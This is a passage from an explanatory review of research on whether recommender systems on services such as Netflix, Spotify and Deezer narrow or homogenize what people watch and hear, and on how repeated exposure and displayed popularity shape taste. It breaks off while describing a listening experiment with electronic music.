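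In the news experiment, while recommendations continued, the loss of variety appeared only after a delay and grew as readers returned to the site more often. It was larger for people whose reading had been narrow before the experiment and smaller for those who seemed more skilled with digital technology. The two findings are compatible because a recommender may keep shifting consumption while it operates but have little lasting effect once it stops, at least after a short trial.

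### A newer recommender against an older one

A large streaming service usually has to choose between its current recommender and a better one. Aridor, Chou and colleagues studied this choice in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026), using 8,559,252 Netflix subscribers over 60 days from February to April 2025. One group kept the recommender as it was at the start. The other received each improvement when Netflix released it, as most subscribers did. The improvements included new model designs and different weights for signals such as plays and thumbs-up ratings. None was designed to promote less popular titles.

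Aridor and colleagues call the top 5% of titles superstars, the bottom 50% the long tail, and the rest the middle tail. The improving recommender showed people fewer superstars and more of the middle tail, and viewing shifted in the same direction. The long tail gained almost nothing. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index fell by 5.7% for recommendations and by 1.2% for plays. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equally popular titles that would produce the same concentration. If that number were 100 with the frozen recommender, it would be about 106 for recommendations and 101 for plays with the improving one. Plays presumably changed less because people also search for titles, continue series they have started and ignore many of the homepage recommendations.

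With the improving recommender, viewing hours rose by 0.37% and the number of different titles each person played rose by 1.2%, so the whole audience's viewing became less concentrated, with no sign that individuals watched a smaller range. It is less clear whether people enjoyed the titles more. They gave 0.57% more positive ratings in total, but the share of titles they rated positively fell slightly. Aridor and colleagues suggest that people would otherwise have skipped the additional titles, which were therefore slightly weaker matches.

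To explain why the middle tail gained most, they use a model in which the recommender falls back on popular titles when it has little data. How much viewer $i$ would enjoy title $j$ depends on the title's general popularity $\mu_j$ and on the viewer's personal liking for it. The system knows the popularity but has only a noisy estimate of the personal part, $\eta_{ij}$, so it gives the title the score

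$$s_{ij} = \mu_j + w_j\,\eta_{ij}, \qquad w_j = \frac{\delta\lambda_j\sigma^2}{1+\delta\lambda_j\sigma^2}$$

Here $\lambda_j$ reflects how much viewing data the title has, $\delta$ is the quality of the technology, and $\sigma^2$ measures how much personal liking varies. The weight $w_j$ is close to 0 for a title with very little data, so its score depends almost entirely on its popularity. The weight approaches 1 for a title with plenty of data.

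Suppose a superstar has a popularity of 2 and a middle-tail title has a popularity of 1. The system estimates one viewer's personal liking at 0 for the superstar and 1.8 for the middle-tail title. It scores each title by multiplying the estimated liking by a weight and adding the popularity. With a weight of 0.5, the middle-tail title scores 1.9, so the system recommends the superstar, which scores 2. Doubling the quality of the technology raises the weight to 0.67 and the middle-tail title's score to 2.2, so the system recommends that title instead.

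A long-tail title with a popularity of 0 and a tenth as much data is much harder to move up the rankings. Its weight rises only from 0.09 to 0.17, so even if the system estimated the viewer's personal liking at 5, the title's score would go from 0.45 to 0.83, still far below the superstar's.

The model fits the results, but the experiment doesn't independently confirm it. The model's main version assumes that better technology helps the middle tail more than the long tail. In the more detailed version above, the middle tail gains more only over a certain range of quality, and beyond that range the long tail gains most. Netflix offers only about 7,000 titles in the United States. Music catalogues are far larger and consist mostly of tracks with little or no data, so a much larger share of them may not benefit from this kind of improvement.

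Sixty days of improvements change a recommender only a little. To estimate the effect of larger changes, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, built a statistical model from 35 days of viewing by about two million Netflix users in the United States. It predicts which title, if any, each person will watch on a given day from their viewing history, with a boost for titles that appear among their recommendations. They then replaced the real recommendations in the model with other lists and calculated what people would have watched. Netflix did not make these changes. The table shows the estimated differences from the current recommender.

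| Replacement | Chance of watching anything | HHI | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorization, an older algorithm | −4% | +37.5% | +1.1% |
| The most popular titles for everyone | −12% | +42.5% | −0.1% |
| Random titles | −16% | −2.5% | −0.7% |

According to the model, both the older algorithm and the popularity list would reduce viewing and concentrate it much more heavily on the biggest titles. The finding on concentration depends on using the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which gives those titles most of the weight. The Gini coefficient barely changes, and falls slightly for the popularity list.

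The model estimates that replacing Netflix's current recommendations with random titles would make viewing only slightly less concentrated. Since random recommendations favour no title, this implies that, in the model, most of the concentration comes from what viewers already want and the current recommender adds little. But the model infers what viewers want from histories they built up while using Netflix's recommender, so it can't be used to estimate what they would have come to want without one.

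Zielnicki and colleagues also asked why people who are recommended a title are more likely to watch it than an average viewer who isn't. They attribute 51.3% of the difference to the recommender picking people who were already more inclined to watch the title, and 6.8% to the general effect of showing someone a title. The remaining 41.9% arises because the people it picks respond more strongly to a recommendation than others would. This effect was greatest for moderately popular titles, consistent with the experiment's finding about the middle tail.

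The researchers tested the model against a separate five-week experiment, in which Netflix showed certain kinds of title more often and others less often to eight groups of about a million users each. The model's predictions of how viewing would shift between titles correlated at 0.86 with the actual shifts. Netflix routinely tests changes of this size, so the result offers less assurance about the model's predictions for replacing every recommendation. The comparison also used a basic, untuned version of matrix factorization. Netflix never used that exact system, and a well-tuned one might have done better.

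All of the 60-day experiment's authors worked at Netflix. Five of the modelling study's six authors also worked there and held a financial stake in the company, and the sixth was a paid contractor. Four of the podcast study's six authors worked at Spotify, and Holtz did the analysis as an intern there. Outsiders can rarely check these results, though the ties don't make them wrong. Pappalardo and colleagues point out that researchers need direct access to a platform's users and recommender to run such experiments, and that platforms restrict access to the results of their own. The published experiments may therefore not be typical of those that companies run.

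### Why the baseline matters

The three experiments that measured concentration across the audience each used a different baseline.

| Experiment | Baseline | Concentration with the recommender being tested |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and Hosanagar, online retailer | No recommendations | Higher |
| Holtz and colleagues, podcasts | Podcasts popular in the user's demographic group | Lower |
| Aridor and colleagues, Netflix | An older version of the same recommender | Lower |

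These results could all be true of a single recommender. In Fleder and Hosanagar's simulation, for example, sales were more concentrated with either collaborative filter than with no recommendations, but less concentrated than with a bestseller list.

Holtz and colleagues offer other explanations for why their findings differ from Lee and Hosanagar's, including the algorithm, the setting and the way each study measured diversity. The measure can't explain the disagreement about concentration, because both studies also calculated Gini coefficients over individual items and still found opposite effects. The algorithm and the setting might explain it, since the retailer's system relied on what other customers had viewed or bought, while Spotify's predicted an interest in podcasts from the music people played. None of the experiments included all the baselines on one service, so they can't show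 how much of the disagreement is due to the baseline.

The baseline may also help explain why individual diversity fell among podcast listeners and news readers. A list of hits or an editor's front page mixes subjects without regard to any one person's interests. Personalized picks cluster around those interests, so each person may sample fewer subjects and have less in common with others. On the retailer's site, the comparison group saw no recommendations, so personalized picks did not replace a shared mix.

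Personalization seems to increase consumption in many settings, compared with showing everyone the same thing. Zielnicki and colleagues cite evidence from Google News, YouTube, the online furniture retailer Wayfair and others. Their citations on how personalization affects diversity include Korganbekova and Zuber, who ran an experiment at Wayfair.

The right baseline depends on the question. To test critics' claim that streaming has made audiences more alike than radio and the charts did, researchers need to compare personalized recommendations with shared lists. The podcast experiment comes closest to that comparison, and it found that personalization made listeners less alike. To test whether people would have more varied habits if they relied on search and their own libraries, researchers need a group that gets no recommendations. The retail experiment had one, but it was about shopping.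 None of these experiments varied music recommendations.

### Years of use and a world without recommenders

The longest of these experiments lasted about five months, but many people have used the same streaming service for years. A short trial can miss effects that build up slowly, as the delay in the news experiment suggests. It can also exaggerate effects that fade as a feature becomes familiar. Lee and Hosanagar raise this possibility for sales, since shoppers may have been more enthusiastic at first than they would have been later.

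The experiments also reveal little about the feedback loop. Spotify chose its podcast recommendations from data collected before the trial and never updated them, so there was no loop to observe. The retailer did update its system, but most of its visitors saw no recommendations, and the system learned from their choices too. If the retailer had shown the panels to everyone, a larger share of its training data would have reflected earlier recommendations, and sales might have become more concentrated than they did.

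Pappalardo and colleagues point out that people in the comparison group, who get no recommendations, can still be affected by what others choose. Someone whose homepage never shows a series may watch it because a friend found it on theirs. This makes the two groups more alike and can hide part of the recommender's effect. The bestseller charts that both groups see may also include hits that recommendations helped to create.

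Comparing the groups also can't test Kinch's complaint that artists now write for a narrower range of sounds. Studios and musicians who adapt to what a recommender favours are responding to its effect on the whole market, and the resulting works reach people in every group. To test the complaint, a service would have to vary its recommender between whole markets that share few artists and listeners, and keep the difference in place long enough for artists to respond.

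## Records of what listeners and countries stream

The experiments above covered shopping, podcasts, news and video. Most of the evidence on music comes from records of what people played, some of which cover tens of millions of listeners over months or years of ordinary use. But people chose for themselves how to listen, so if heavy users of recommendations have narrow habits, the recommendations may have narrowed them, or people with narrow habits may find recommendations more useful.

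Streaming let people play anything in a huge catalogue without paying for each song, and recommenders influence which of those songs they play. Comparisons between streaming records and what came before usually capture the combined effect of both changes.

### Organic and programmed listening on Spotify

Anderson and colleagues analysed about 70 billion plays by more than 100 million Spotify users in the first 28 days of July 2019. They classed listening to playlists made by other users as organic, and listening to curated playlists and automatically generated radio stations as programmed. For each kind of listening, they gave each user a generalist-specialist score, which measures how similar the songs are to one another. For the vast majority of users, the programmed songs were more alike than the organic ones.

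The recommender may have narrowed what these people heard. But Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that people may also turn to recommendations when they want more of the same and to search when they want to explore. Someone who plays a jazz station while cooking and picks everything else by hand would have narrow programmed listening, even if the station had no influence on their other choices.

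The definition of "programmed" also includes playlists made by Spotify's editors. A folk playlist, for example, is narrow because an editor chose only folk songs. The gap between the two scores therefore can't be attributed to algorithms alone.

Part of the gap could also arise because the score, which is higher for narrower listening, falls as the number of songs grows. Suppose the cosine between any two songs on Spotify's map is 0.2, and a listener plays each song once. The listener scores 0.60 with five songs, 0.46 with 50 and 0.45 with 500. A person with only a few programmed plays would therefore seem narrower in those plays, even if all their songs came from the same pool. Anderson and colleagues adjust for the number of plays when they compare different people, but describe no such adjustment when they compare one person's two scores. The average user played about 700 songs in the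 month, so this should matter mainly for people who seldom use recommendations.

People whose listening became more varied between July 2018 and July 2019 shifted towards their own playlists and away from every kind of programmed listening, including radio, editorial playlists and charts. This could mean that recommendations keep people's listening narrow, or that people who become curious about new kinds of music start building playlists because the recommendations don't cover them. A randomized test in the same paper gives some support to the second explanation, because it suggests that recommendations suit specialists better, which would give specialists more reason to use them. Ranking songs by their similarity to a user's past listening, instead of by popularity, raised plays by 26% among specialists but only 10% among generalists.

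Most people's position changed little. Scores in July 2018 had a correlation of 0.72 with the same people's scores a month later and 0.56 with their scores a year later. Few people's habits change much in a month, so the first figure is probably below 1 mainly because a month of listening is a noisy sample. If noise is the only reason, the underlying correlation over the year is 0.56 divided by 0.72, or about 0.78. Anderson and colleagues conclude that the variety of a person's listening is an inherent trait. However, they converted the scores to ranks among users with similar numbers of plays, so the correlation would be the same even if everybody's listening had narrowed by the same amount.

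Spotify users with more varied listening were also more likely to stay. A year later, specialists were more likely than generalists to have left, by 25 percentage points among the least active subscribers and 10 points among highly active ones. Among the most active users of the free version, extreme generalists were 35 points more likely than extreme specialists to have become paying subscribers. These comparisons are between people with similar numbers of plays, so the differences don't arise simply because generalists listen more. Anderson and colleagues point out that a love of music may explain both varied listening and a lasting subscription. If variety itself keeps people subscribed, a service that narrows listening to gain plays today will lose money later, so it would have a commercial reason to stop.

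### Editors and algorithms on Deezer

In *Follow the guides*, Villermet, Poiroux and colleagues (2021) separated the choices of editors from those of algorithms. The study is part of RECORDS, a French project that brings together social scientists, computer scientists and the streaming service Deezer. They analysed everything that 8,639 randomly chosen Deezer subscribers in France played for at least 30 seconds in 2019, about 51 million plays. They divided the subscribers into four groups by how they reached the songs. Subscribers vary continuously, so the groups are only a convenience. The middle three columns of the table describe a typical member of each group.

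| Group | Share of users | Organic plays | Algorithmic plays | Editorial plays | Different songs per 100 plays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leans on algorithms | 11% | 36% | 58% | 6% | 39 |
| Leans on editors | 8% | 55% | 7% | 38% | 41 |
| Mostly chooses | 19% | 70% | 23% | 7% | 38 |
| Almost always chooses | 62% | 94% | 2% | 4% | 28 |

Deezer users who chose almost all their music themselves repeated songs the most, using the service as a library of music they already knew. Those who used recommendations even moderately repeated songs less.

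Algorithms recommended less popular artists than editors did. Villermet and colleagues sorted artists by popularity into four bands with equal total plays, with 73 artists in the top band and 166,869 in the bottom one. Their figures imply that about 16% of algorithmic plays went to the 73 most popular artists, compared with 26% of organic plays and 31% of editorial plays. In all four groups, algorithmic plays leaned towards less popular artists and editorial plays towards more popular ones. Algorithms with a popularity bias would be expected to favour more popular artists, at least compared with what people pick for themselves.

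These results seem to contradict Anderson and colleagues' because the two studies measured different things. If a personalized mix played fifty little-known techno tracks once each, Villermet and colleagues would count the listening as varied, since no track was repeated and none was by a star. Anderson and colleagues would classify the listener as a specialist, because the tracks would lie close together on Spotify's map. An algorithm can therefore help people find more songs by less famous artists while keeping them within one style.

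On Deezer, as on other services, people return on their own to songs that a recommender first showed them. Those repeats count as organic, which makes organic listening look repetitive and hides the recommender's influence. The records also contain little information about the listeners. Thomas Louail, one of the researchers, says in *Do algorithms keep playing the same old song?* (Koppe, 2021) that "we know nothing about listeners' expectations". To learn more about them, the RECORDS team planned to combine the listening histories with a questionnaire and interviews.

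### A comparison with French radio

Villermet and colleagues also collected a year of playlists from 39 French radio stations, which provides part of the comparison between streaming and radio that Hesmondhalgh and colleagues found missing. Most stations repeated songs far more than the subscribers did, and two played only three or four different songs per 100 plays. Only France Musique and FIP, both publicly funded, repeated songs less than all four groups of subscribers did.

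The comparison exaggerates how repetitive radio is for an individual listener. A station that plays 12 songs an hour, day and night, makes about 105,000 plays a year, while the average subscriber made 5,900. To reach 40 different songs per 100 plays, the station would need 42,000 songs and the subscriber about 2,400. Subscribers who played more music also repeated it more. Someone who listens to the radio for an hour a day hears a small sample of the station's output, with fewer repeats than the full schedule contains. Villermet and colleagues had no records of individual radio listeners, so they couldn't compare them with subscribers.

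The number of plays does not affect the measure of artists' popularity in the same way. On that measure, all four groups of subscribers ranked near the middle of the radio stations. The researchers could match only 83% of the songs on the radio to Deezer's listening data and left out the rest, which probably made the stations look more mainstream than they were. Streaming users in France therefore don't seem to have heard artists who were more obscure than those on the radio, even if they heard a wider range of songs.

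### What changes when people start streaming

The Deezer and Spotify studies compare people who already stream. In *Changing Their Tune*, Datta, Knox and Bronnenberg (2018) followed people as they started streaming. They used data from a service that records what its members play on different devices and programs, including Spotify and iTunes, so they could see whether Spotify added to people's other listening or replaced it. They matched 448 people who started using Spotify between May 2014 and August 2015 with 448 similar people who did not. The table shows how much more the adopters' weekly listening changed than their matches' did.

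| Weekly listening | First two weeks | Weeks 2 to 24 | From week 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plays on all platforms | +132% | +63% | +49% |
| Different artists | +62% | +31% | +32% |
| Different songs | +49% | +30% | +31% |
| Different genres | +43% | +23% | +22% |

Some of the extra variety came from playing more music, but adopters also spread their plays more evenly over artists. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which measures how concentrated a person's weekly plays were across artists, fell from 0.20 to about 0.17 in the long run. Before adoption, 17% of the different artists an adopter played in a week were among the 100 most popular in their region. That share fell by 2.8 percentage points in the first two weeks and was still 1.2 points lower after week 25, although the later difference is only marginally significant.

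The study also shows what people did with music that was new to them. People who joined Spotify tried more new artists but came back to a smaller share of them (56% in the long run, compared with 60% before). However, they played their favourite new song more often, relative to their overall favourite, than they had before joining. This suggests that trying more music helped them find songs they liked, although the same measure for artists showed no lasting change.

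Datta and colleagues attribute the results to price. People who buy music pay for each additional song, while streaming users can try another at no extra charge. Discovery increased more among people whose listening had been narrow, as one would expect if cost had held some of them back.

The dates also point to the catalogue more than to today's algorithms. Spotify made its important changes to recommendations in the last 16 weeks of the data and launched Discover Weekly, its personalized playlist of unfamiliar songs, 12 days before the data end. For most of the study, therefore, people who joined Spotify gained a huge catalogue and some curated playlists, but little of the personalization that followed.

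People may join Spotify because they have become more interested in music, and that interest could broaden their listening even without Spotify. Datta and colleagues checked whether adopters were already changing faster than their matches before they joined, and found no sign of it. The check can't rule out a burst of interest that began the same week. The sample was also unusual. Participants were about 22 on average, there were three men for every woman, and all were enthusiastic enough about music to join a tracking service.

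### Whether joining Spotify makes listeners more alike

Each adopter's listening became more varied, but adopters could still have become more alike. Knox, Datta and Bronnenberg (2017), in *The Impact of Music Streaming on the Similarity of Listening Behavior*, reported strong evidence that Spotify made pairs of listeners less alike for at least five months. Knox and Datta revised this answer in *Streaming Services and the Homogenization of Music Consumption* (2020), reporting that joining Spotify made listeners more alike. When they adjusted for the wider range of music each listener now played, however, they found that listeners had become less alike.

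The adjustment can reverse the result because people who listen to more artists overlap more by chance. Suppose two people each pick 10 artists at random from a catalogue of 100. On average they will have one artist in common, a Jaccard overlap of 1 in 19, or 0.05. If each picks 20 at random instead, they will share four on average, an overlap of 4 in 36, or 0.11. If they actually share three, their overlap is 3 in 37, or 0.08, which is higher than before but lower than chance would produce.

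The unadjusted result is the relevant one for critics who worry that everyone now hears the same music, and it supports them. The adjusted result is better evidence on whether Spotify steers people towards the same artists, and it suggests that Spotify steers them towards different ones. Knox and Datta conclude that streaming services expand people's listening while making it more individual.

Knox and Datta's later version, *Platform-Guided Consumption Similarity* (2023), gives more weight to steering. It examines whether adopters become more alike because Spotify concentrates their listening on the artists it promotes. A short Marketing Science Institute summary, *Does Music Streaming Favor the Mainstream?*, appears to describe this version. According to the summary, algorithms seem to make consumers more alike and favour promoted artists, while collective diversity stays largely unchanged.

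However, a before-and-after comparison can't show that algorithms caused this. In 2017, Spotify's most popular playlist, "Today's Top Hits", had 18 million followers. A shared playlist of that size could make listeners more alike without personalization.

### Whether countries' charts are converging

Bello and Garcia (2021), in *Cultural Divergence in Popular Music*, followed the charts of 39 countries on Spotify and iTunes over four years. From 2017 onwards, countries' charts became more distinct from one another, and together they contained a growing number of different songs, artists and record labels. The change began at the top of the charts and was faster there than lower down. If streaming were drawing the whole world towards the same hits, countries' charts should instead have had more and more songs in common.

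In *Local Trends in Global Music Streaming*, Way, Garcia-Gathright and Cramer (2020) similarly found, using Spotify's own data, that listeners' preference for artists from their own country grew between 2014 and 2019.

Language seems to be one reason countries' charts differ. Schnidman (2024), in *Playing to the Algorithm*, mapped which countries shared songs in Spotify's daily Top 200. The countries formed two main clusters, the Spanish-speaking countries and all the others. Within the second cluster, the Nordic, East Asian and English-speaking countries formed smaller groups.

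None of this shows that recommenders protect local music. Bello and Garcia saw the same trend on iTunes, where people bought downloads, so Spotify's recommender is unlikely to be the whole cause. The mix of people using streaming may also have changed as it spread. If a service's first users in a country are young fans of international pop and everyone else joins later, the national chart will become more local even if no one's habits change.

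Charts also don't measure the variety of listening within a country, so two countries' charts can diverge while people within each country become more alike in what they play. Suppose two countries start with the same ten songs in their top tens and later have none in common. The number of different songs across the two charts has doubled from ten to twenty, but listeners in each country might now divide their time among fewer songs than before.

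### Whether recommenders under-serve local music

A country's listeners could be turning to local artists even while the recommender steers them away. *Is Spotify's AI 'killing' Australian music?* gives some evidence of this steering, from a February 2025 analysis of 2.27 million tracks and 5,000 Spotify playlists in seven English-speaking countries. AI-generated Australian playlists relied heavily on global listening patterns and were less likely than editors' playlists to include regional music. The same was true in the UK.

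On Deezer, editors favoured stars while algorithms favoured lesser-known artists. This is compatible with the Australian finding, since an artist can be obscure and American, or famous and Australian. Collaborative filtering would tend to recommend American artists to Australians if it pools listeners across borders, because Australians who like indie rock share much of their taste with a far larger number of Americans, whose histories then dominate the data. The Australian study analysed the contents of playlists, not records of plays, so it doesn't show how much these playlists changed what Australians heard.

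Researchers have also tested recommenders directly by training them on listening histories and comparing the share of local music in the recommendations with the share in the histories. Lesota, Parada-Cabaleiro and colleagues (2022) did this in *Traces of Globalization in Online Music Consumption Patterns*, using LFM-2b, a public set of about two billion plays logged on Last.fm. Some recommenders suggested a larger share of local music than the histories contained, and others suggested a smaller share.

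Matrosova, Marey and colleagues (2024) repeated the test with Deezer's data in *Do Recommender Systems Promote Local Music?* They found that Deezer's users differed considerably from Last.fm's in how much local music they played, and that the recommenders' biases differed too. Settings the original study had not explored could also change the conclusion on both datasets. A finding that an algorithm harms local music may therefore hold only for the users and settings tested.

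Researchers also need to know an artist's country to decide whether a song is local, and these labels are often missing, unreliable or inconsistent. A band may have members from three countries, or a singer may have moved abroad as a child. Missing labels distort the results most when they are more common among obscure artists. Suppose 30 of every 100 songs in people's histories are local, 10 by famous artists and 20 by obscure ones. The recommender also returns 30 local songs, but 25 are by famous artists and 5 by obscure ones. With complete labels, the share of local music is unchanged. If only the famous artists have labels, the measured share rises from 10% to 25%, and the recommender appears to promote local music when it has only shifted plays from obscure local artists to famous ones.

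### How producers respond

Kinch's complaint was about the music artists make. Streaming changes their incentives even without a recommender, because of how services pay. Spotify divides revenue according to each song's share of all plays longer than 30 seconds, so a play of a three-minute song earns as much as a play of a six-minute one. An hour of listening gives an artist about 17 plays if the songs last three and a half minutes, and 20 if they last three.

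A recommender can add to this pressure if it favours songs with certain features. In a newer version of the same paper, Schnidman (2026) tries to isolate the recommender's effect with an economic model of the music market. The model uses 160 million listening sessions from July to September 2018 and Spotify's charts. In the model, the recommender influences whether listeners come across a song, listeners decide whether to play it, and record labels release a song if they expect it to earn more than it costs. Schnidman then replaces the recommender and calculates which songs labels would release.

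With random recommendations, songs would be 8 seconds longer on average. Labels would release fewer songs because each would earn less, and the benefit to listeners would be about 2% lower. With recommendations based only on popularity, songs would be 3 seconds shorter and the benefit to listeners would be about 5% lower. Schnidman concludes that Spotify's recommender has reduced the variety of music on offer but increased the number of songs and left listeners better off.

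The result on length depends on how the model represents the recommender. Schnidman can't see how Spotify selects songs, so the model estimates the recommender's preferences from whether listeners finish a song, because Spotify reportedly rewards songs that people complete. An increase in length of one standard deviation, a little under two minutes, is estimated to lower the odds of finishing by 17%. But people are less likely to finish a long song whoever chose it, so the estimate could look the same even if Spotify's system didn't use length.

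Schnidman also writes that listeners prefer longer songs while the recommender favors shorter ones. But in the model's estimates, listeners are also slightly less likely to play longer songs, with odds 2% to 3% lower. The size of the effect is just as uncertain. In the 2024 version, the estimated change in song length under random recommendations was 33 seconds, four times the current figure, and the estimated loss to listeners was 4%.

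Songs have become shorter. In the 2024 version, Schnidman compared songs on Billboard's Hot 100, the main US singles chart, before and after each new way of selling music. Songs became 21 seconds shorter after digital downloads arrived, so the trend began before streaming. They became 12 seconds shorter after streaming arrived in 2011, and a further 24 seconds shorter after Spotify introduced recommendations in 2015. These comparisons between periods don't isolate the effects of streaming or its algorithms, because anything else that shortened songs after 2015 would count towards the 24 seconds.

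Schnidman reports that music executives have confirmed releasing shorter and more danceable songs to suit the recommender. This is good evidence that labels try to tailor songs to it, but they may be wrong about which songs it promotes. In Schnidman's own estimates, more danceable songs do slightly worse with the recommender.

### Whether songs are becoming more alike

Songs can get shorter without becoming more similar. If every song lost 8 seconds, their lengths would vary as much as before. The 2024 version of Schnidman's paper did report that lengths would vary more under random recommendations, but the summary of results in the 2026 version no longer includes that finding. Length is also a small part of what Kinch meant by a "narrow sonic wall".

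Variety depends partly on who can reach an audience, and playlists may have helped smaller producers do so. *Platform Power Struggle* (Aguiar, Waldfogel and Zeijen, 2024) examines Spotify's ability to test songs and choose which to promote. It finds that between 2017 and 2020, Spotify's playlists tested and promoted proportionately more songs from independent labels. This shifts attention away from the three major record companies, though independent songs may not sound different from theirs.

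The earlier shift to digital music had mixed effects. Schnidman cites Benner and Waldfogel (2016), who found that after the shift, major labels released fewer albums and relied more on artists who had already succeeded, while independent labels released more albums. Whether variety seemed to shrink or grow would therefore have depended on which labels an analyst examined.

Studies of sound recordings disagree about whether popular music has become less varied over the long term. *Measuring the Evolution of Contemporary Western Popular Music* (Serrà, Corral and colleagues, 2012) analysed recordings from 1955 to 2010 and found less variety over time in how pitches follow one another and in timbre, the quality that distinguishes one instrument or production style from another. *The Evolution of Popular Music* (Mauch, MacCallum and colleagues, 2015) analysed about 17,000 songs from the US charts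 between 1960 and 2010 and found that variety dipped in the mid-1980s and then recovered, with no steady decline. Both sets of recordings end the year before Spotify reached the United States, so any narrowing they show must have begun without it.

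## Whether repeated exposure changes what people like

The experiments and listening records above measured what people play, which can change while their taste stays the same. A recommender homogenizes taste itself only if hearing certain music often makes people like it, and they keep liking it after the recommendations stop. Psychologists have studied familiarity and liking for more than a century, but few researchers have tested whether recommendations change what people like, or for how long.

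### Familiarity and liking

People tend to like something more after encountering it repeatedly, even without any other reason to like it. The psychologist Robert Zajonc described this mere-exposure effect in 1968. But people can also tire of a song they hear too often. Another psychologist, Daniel Berlyne, proposed that liking follows an inverted U, rising as a piece of music becomes familiar and falling as it becomes tedious. According to *Discovery Dynamics* (2022), a study of listening on Deezer, Berlyne thought that pleasure also follows an inverted U as music becomes more complex.

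The evidence for Berlyne's full curve is mixed. In *Assessing the Impact of Music Recommendation Diversity on Listeners*, Porcaro, Gómez and Castillo (2022) cite studies that support him and others that contradict him, including a 2017 study in which repeated listening increased liking regardless of the music's complexity. But they report wide agreement that familiarity plays a large part in what music people come to prefer.

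If Berlyne was right, recommending a song may make someone who has heard it twice like it more, and someone who has heard it two hundred times like it less. Repetition then wouldn't push everyone's taste steadily towards the hits, because people hear hits most and are likely to tire of them first.

Streaming records let researchers study repeated exposure in far more people than laboratory experiments can include. *Discovery Dynamics* uses Deezer's records of people discovering new songs and finds that the size of the mere-exposure effect depends on both the song and the listener. But Deezer listeners, unlike laboratory participants, mostly choose how often they hear a song. People replay songs they already like, so frequent plays may result from liking a song rather than cause it.

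Even when exposure comes first, it may reveal a taste that was already there. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026), a work of economic theory, models how people learn their own preferences from what they consume. A consumer estimates how much they will enjoy something, tries it, and revises the estimate based on the difference between actual and expected enjoyment. When people consume several things together, that difference can change their estimates for all of them. Someone who has heard techno only in crowded clubs, for example, may not know whether they dislike the music or the crowds.

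If exposure creates tastes, a recommender that plays everyone the same songs could give them the same taste. If exposure only reveals tastes people already have, the same recommender would leave them unaware of other music they would have enjoyed, but their underlying tastes would stay as different as before. Either process could explain an experiment in which people like a genre more after hearing it.

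### Predictions that shift people's ratings

Some recommenders show people a prediction of how much they will like something. In *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects* (2011), Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues tested whether such predictions influence people's own ratings. They analysed responses from 206 people who watched the same episode of a little-known sitcom and then rated it out of five. Twenty-nine saw no prediction. The researchers told each of the others that a recommender predicted they would rate it either 1.5 or 4.5, but chose the number at random.

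People's ratings moved towards the number they had seen. Psychologists call this anchoring, in which people start from a figure in front of them and adjust too little. The same effect appeared in two further experiments, one with television programmes and one with jokes. *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?*, the 2013 journal article on this work, reports that ratings shifted in proportion to how much the predictions had been altered, and that the effect depended on how reliable people thought the system was.

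In 2019, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, in *Reducing Recommender System Biases*, used a working recommender to predict how people would rate jokes, then raised some predictions by one star and lowered others by one star. After allowing for the original predictions, people rated jokes with raised predictions 0.45 to 0.80 stars higher than jokes with lowered ones, or 22% to 40% of the two-star gap. The difference was largest when people saw the prediction as a precise number, but none of the seven display designs removed it.

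People probably didn't actually enjoy the items more. In the sitcom experiment, seeing the prediction after the episode had the same effect as seeing it before. A prediction shown afterward can't have changed the experience of watching, so it probably changed how people judged or reported it. People also gave their ratings immediately, so the experiments can't show whether the effect lasted even a day.

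Anchoring may do more damage to a recommender's data. Suppose someone would have given a joke 3 stars, but sees that the system predicts 4 and gives it 3.3. The system now seems more accurate than it is, and it learns from an inflated rating. This is less of a problem in music streaming, where few listeners rate songs.

### Download counts in the Music Lab

People also respond to what others have chosen. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) reported two experiments on a website called Music Lab. The 14,341 participants, mostly recruited from a website for teenagers, could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands.

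Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. Others also saw how many times earlier participants had downloaded each song, and the researchers randomly assigned each of these people to one of eight "worlds". Download counts started at zero in every world, and people saw only the counts from their own. The researchers could therefore compare how popular the same songs became in eight similar audiences, which is impossible in a real market.

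In all eight worlds of both experiments, downloads were more unequal than among people who saw no counts. Success was also less predictable. For each song $i$, the researchers averaged the difference in its share of downloads over every pair of the $W$ worlds:

$$u_i = \frac{1}{\binom{W}{2}} \sum_{j<k} |m_{i,j} - m_{i,k}|$$

Here $m_{i,j}$ is the song's share in world $j$. With three worlds, a song with shares of 2%, 2% and 8% would have an average difference of 4 percentage points between worlds. The songs that people downloaded most when they saw no counts rarely did badly in the eight worlds, and the least downloaded rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

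Inequality and unpredictability were greater in the second experiment, which listed songs in order of downloads instead of arranging them randomly in a grid. The ordering made popularity more obvious but also put popular songs at the top of the page, so their position may explain part of the increase.

Salganik and colleagues conclude that markets with social influence don't simply add up people's existing preferences. But they measured success by downloads, and people could download a song only after listening to it. The download counts they displayed may have mainly affected which songs people tried. If 60 people try one song, 40 try another, and half of each group download the song they tried, the songs get 30 and 20 downloads even though people like them equally.

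Each person also took part only once, so the experiment can't show whether anyone's taste had changed a week later. It is still strong evidence that popularity affects choice. Salganik and colleagues expected social influence to be much stronger in real markets, where people also encounter marketing, reviews and each other's opinions.

Popularity can also affect what people make. *Popularity Feedback Constrains Innovation in Cultural Markets* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants saw the 12 latest images in a growing chain of creations. In chains where they could also see how popular the images were, the images were more alike in pixels, meaning and ancestry. This supports part of Kinch's complaint about the range of music artists make, but it doesn't show that anyone's taste changed.

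### Weeks of unfamiliar music

Porcaro and colleagues came closer to measuring taste by giving people unfamiliar music for several weeks. They recruited 110 people aged 18 to 42 in Italy, Spain and Portugal who didn't listen to electronic music often. After four weeks of ordinary listening, participants heard a three-minute mix of electronic tracks every weekday for another four weeks. Half heard a different genre each day, and the other half heard only trance. Everyone then went back to ordinary listening for four weeks before answering a final questionnaire.

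The researchers measured openness by asking whether people were willing to listen to an hour of electronic music once a month, once a fortnight, once a week, twice a week and every day. Each "yes" scored one point. The analysis covers 94 participants, 45 in the diverse group and 49 in the trance group. It excludes the rest, who missed too many sessions or questionnaires.

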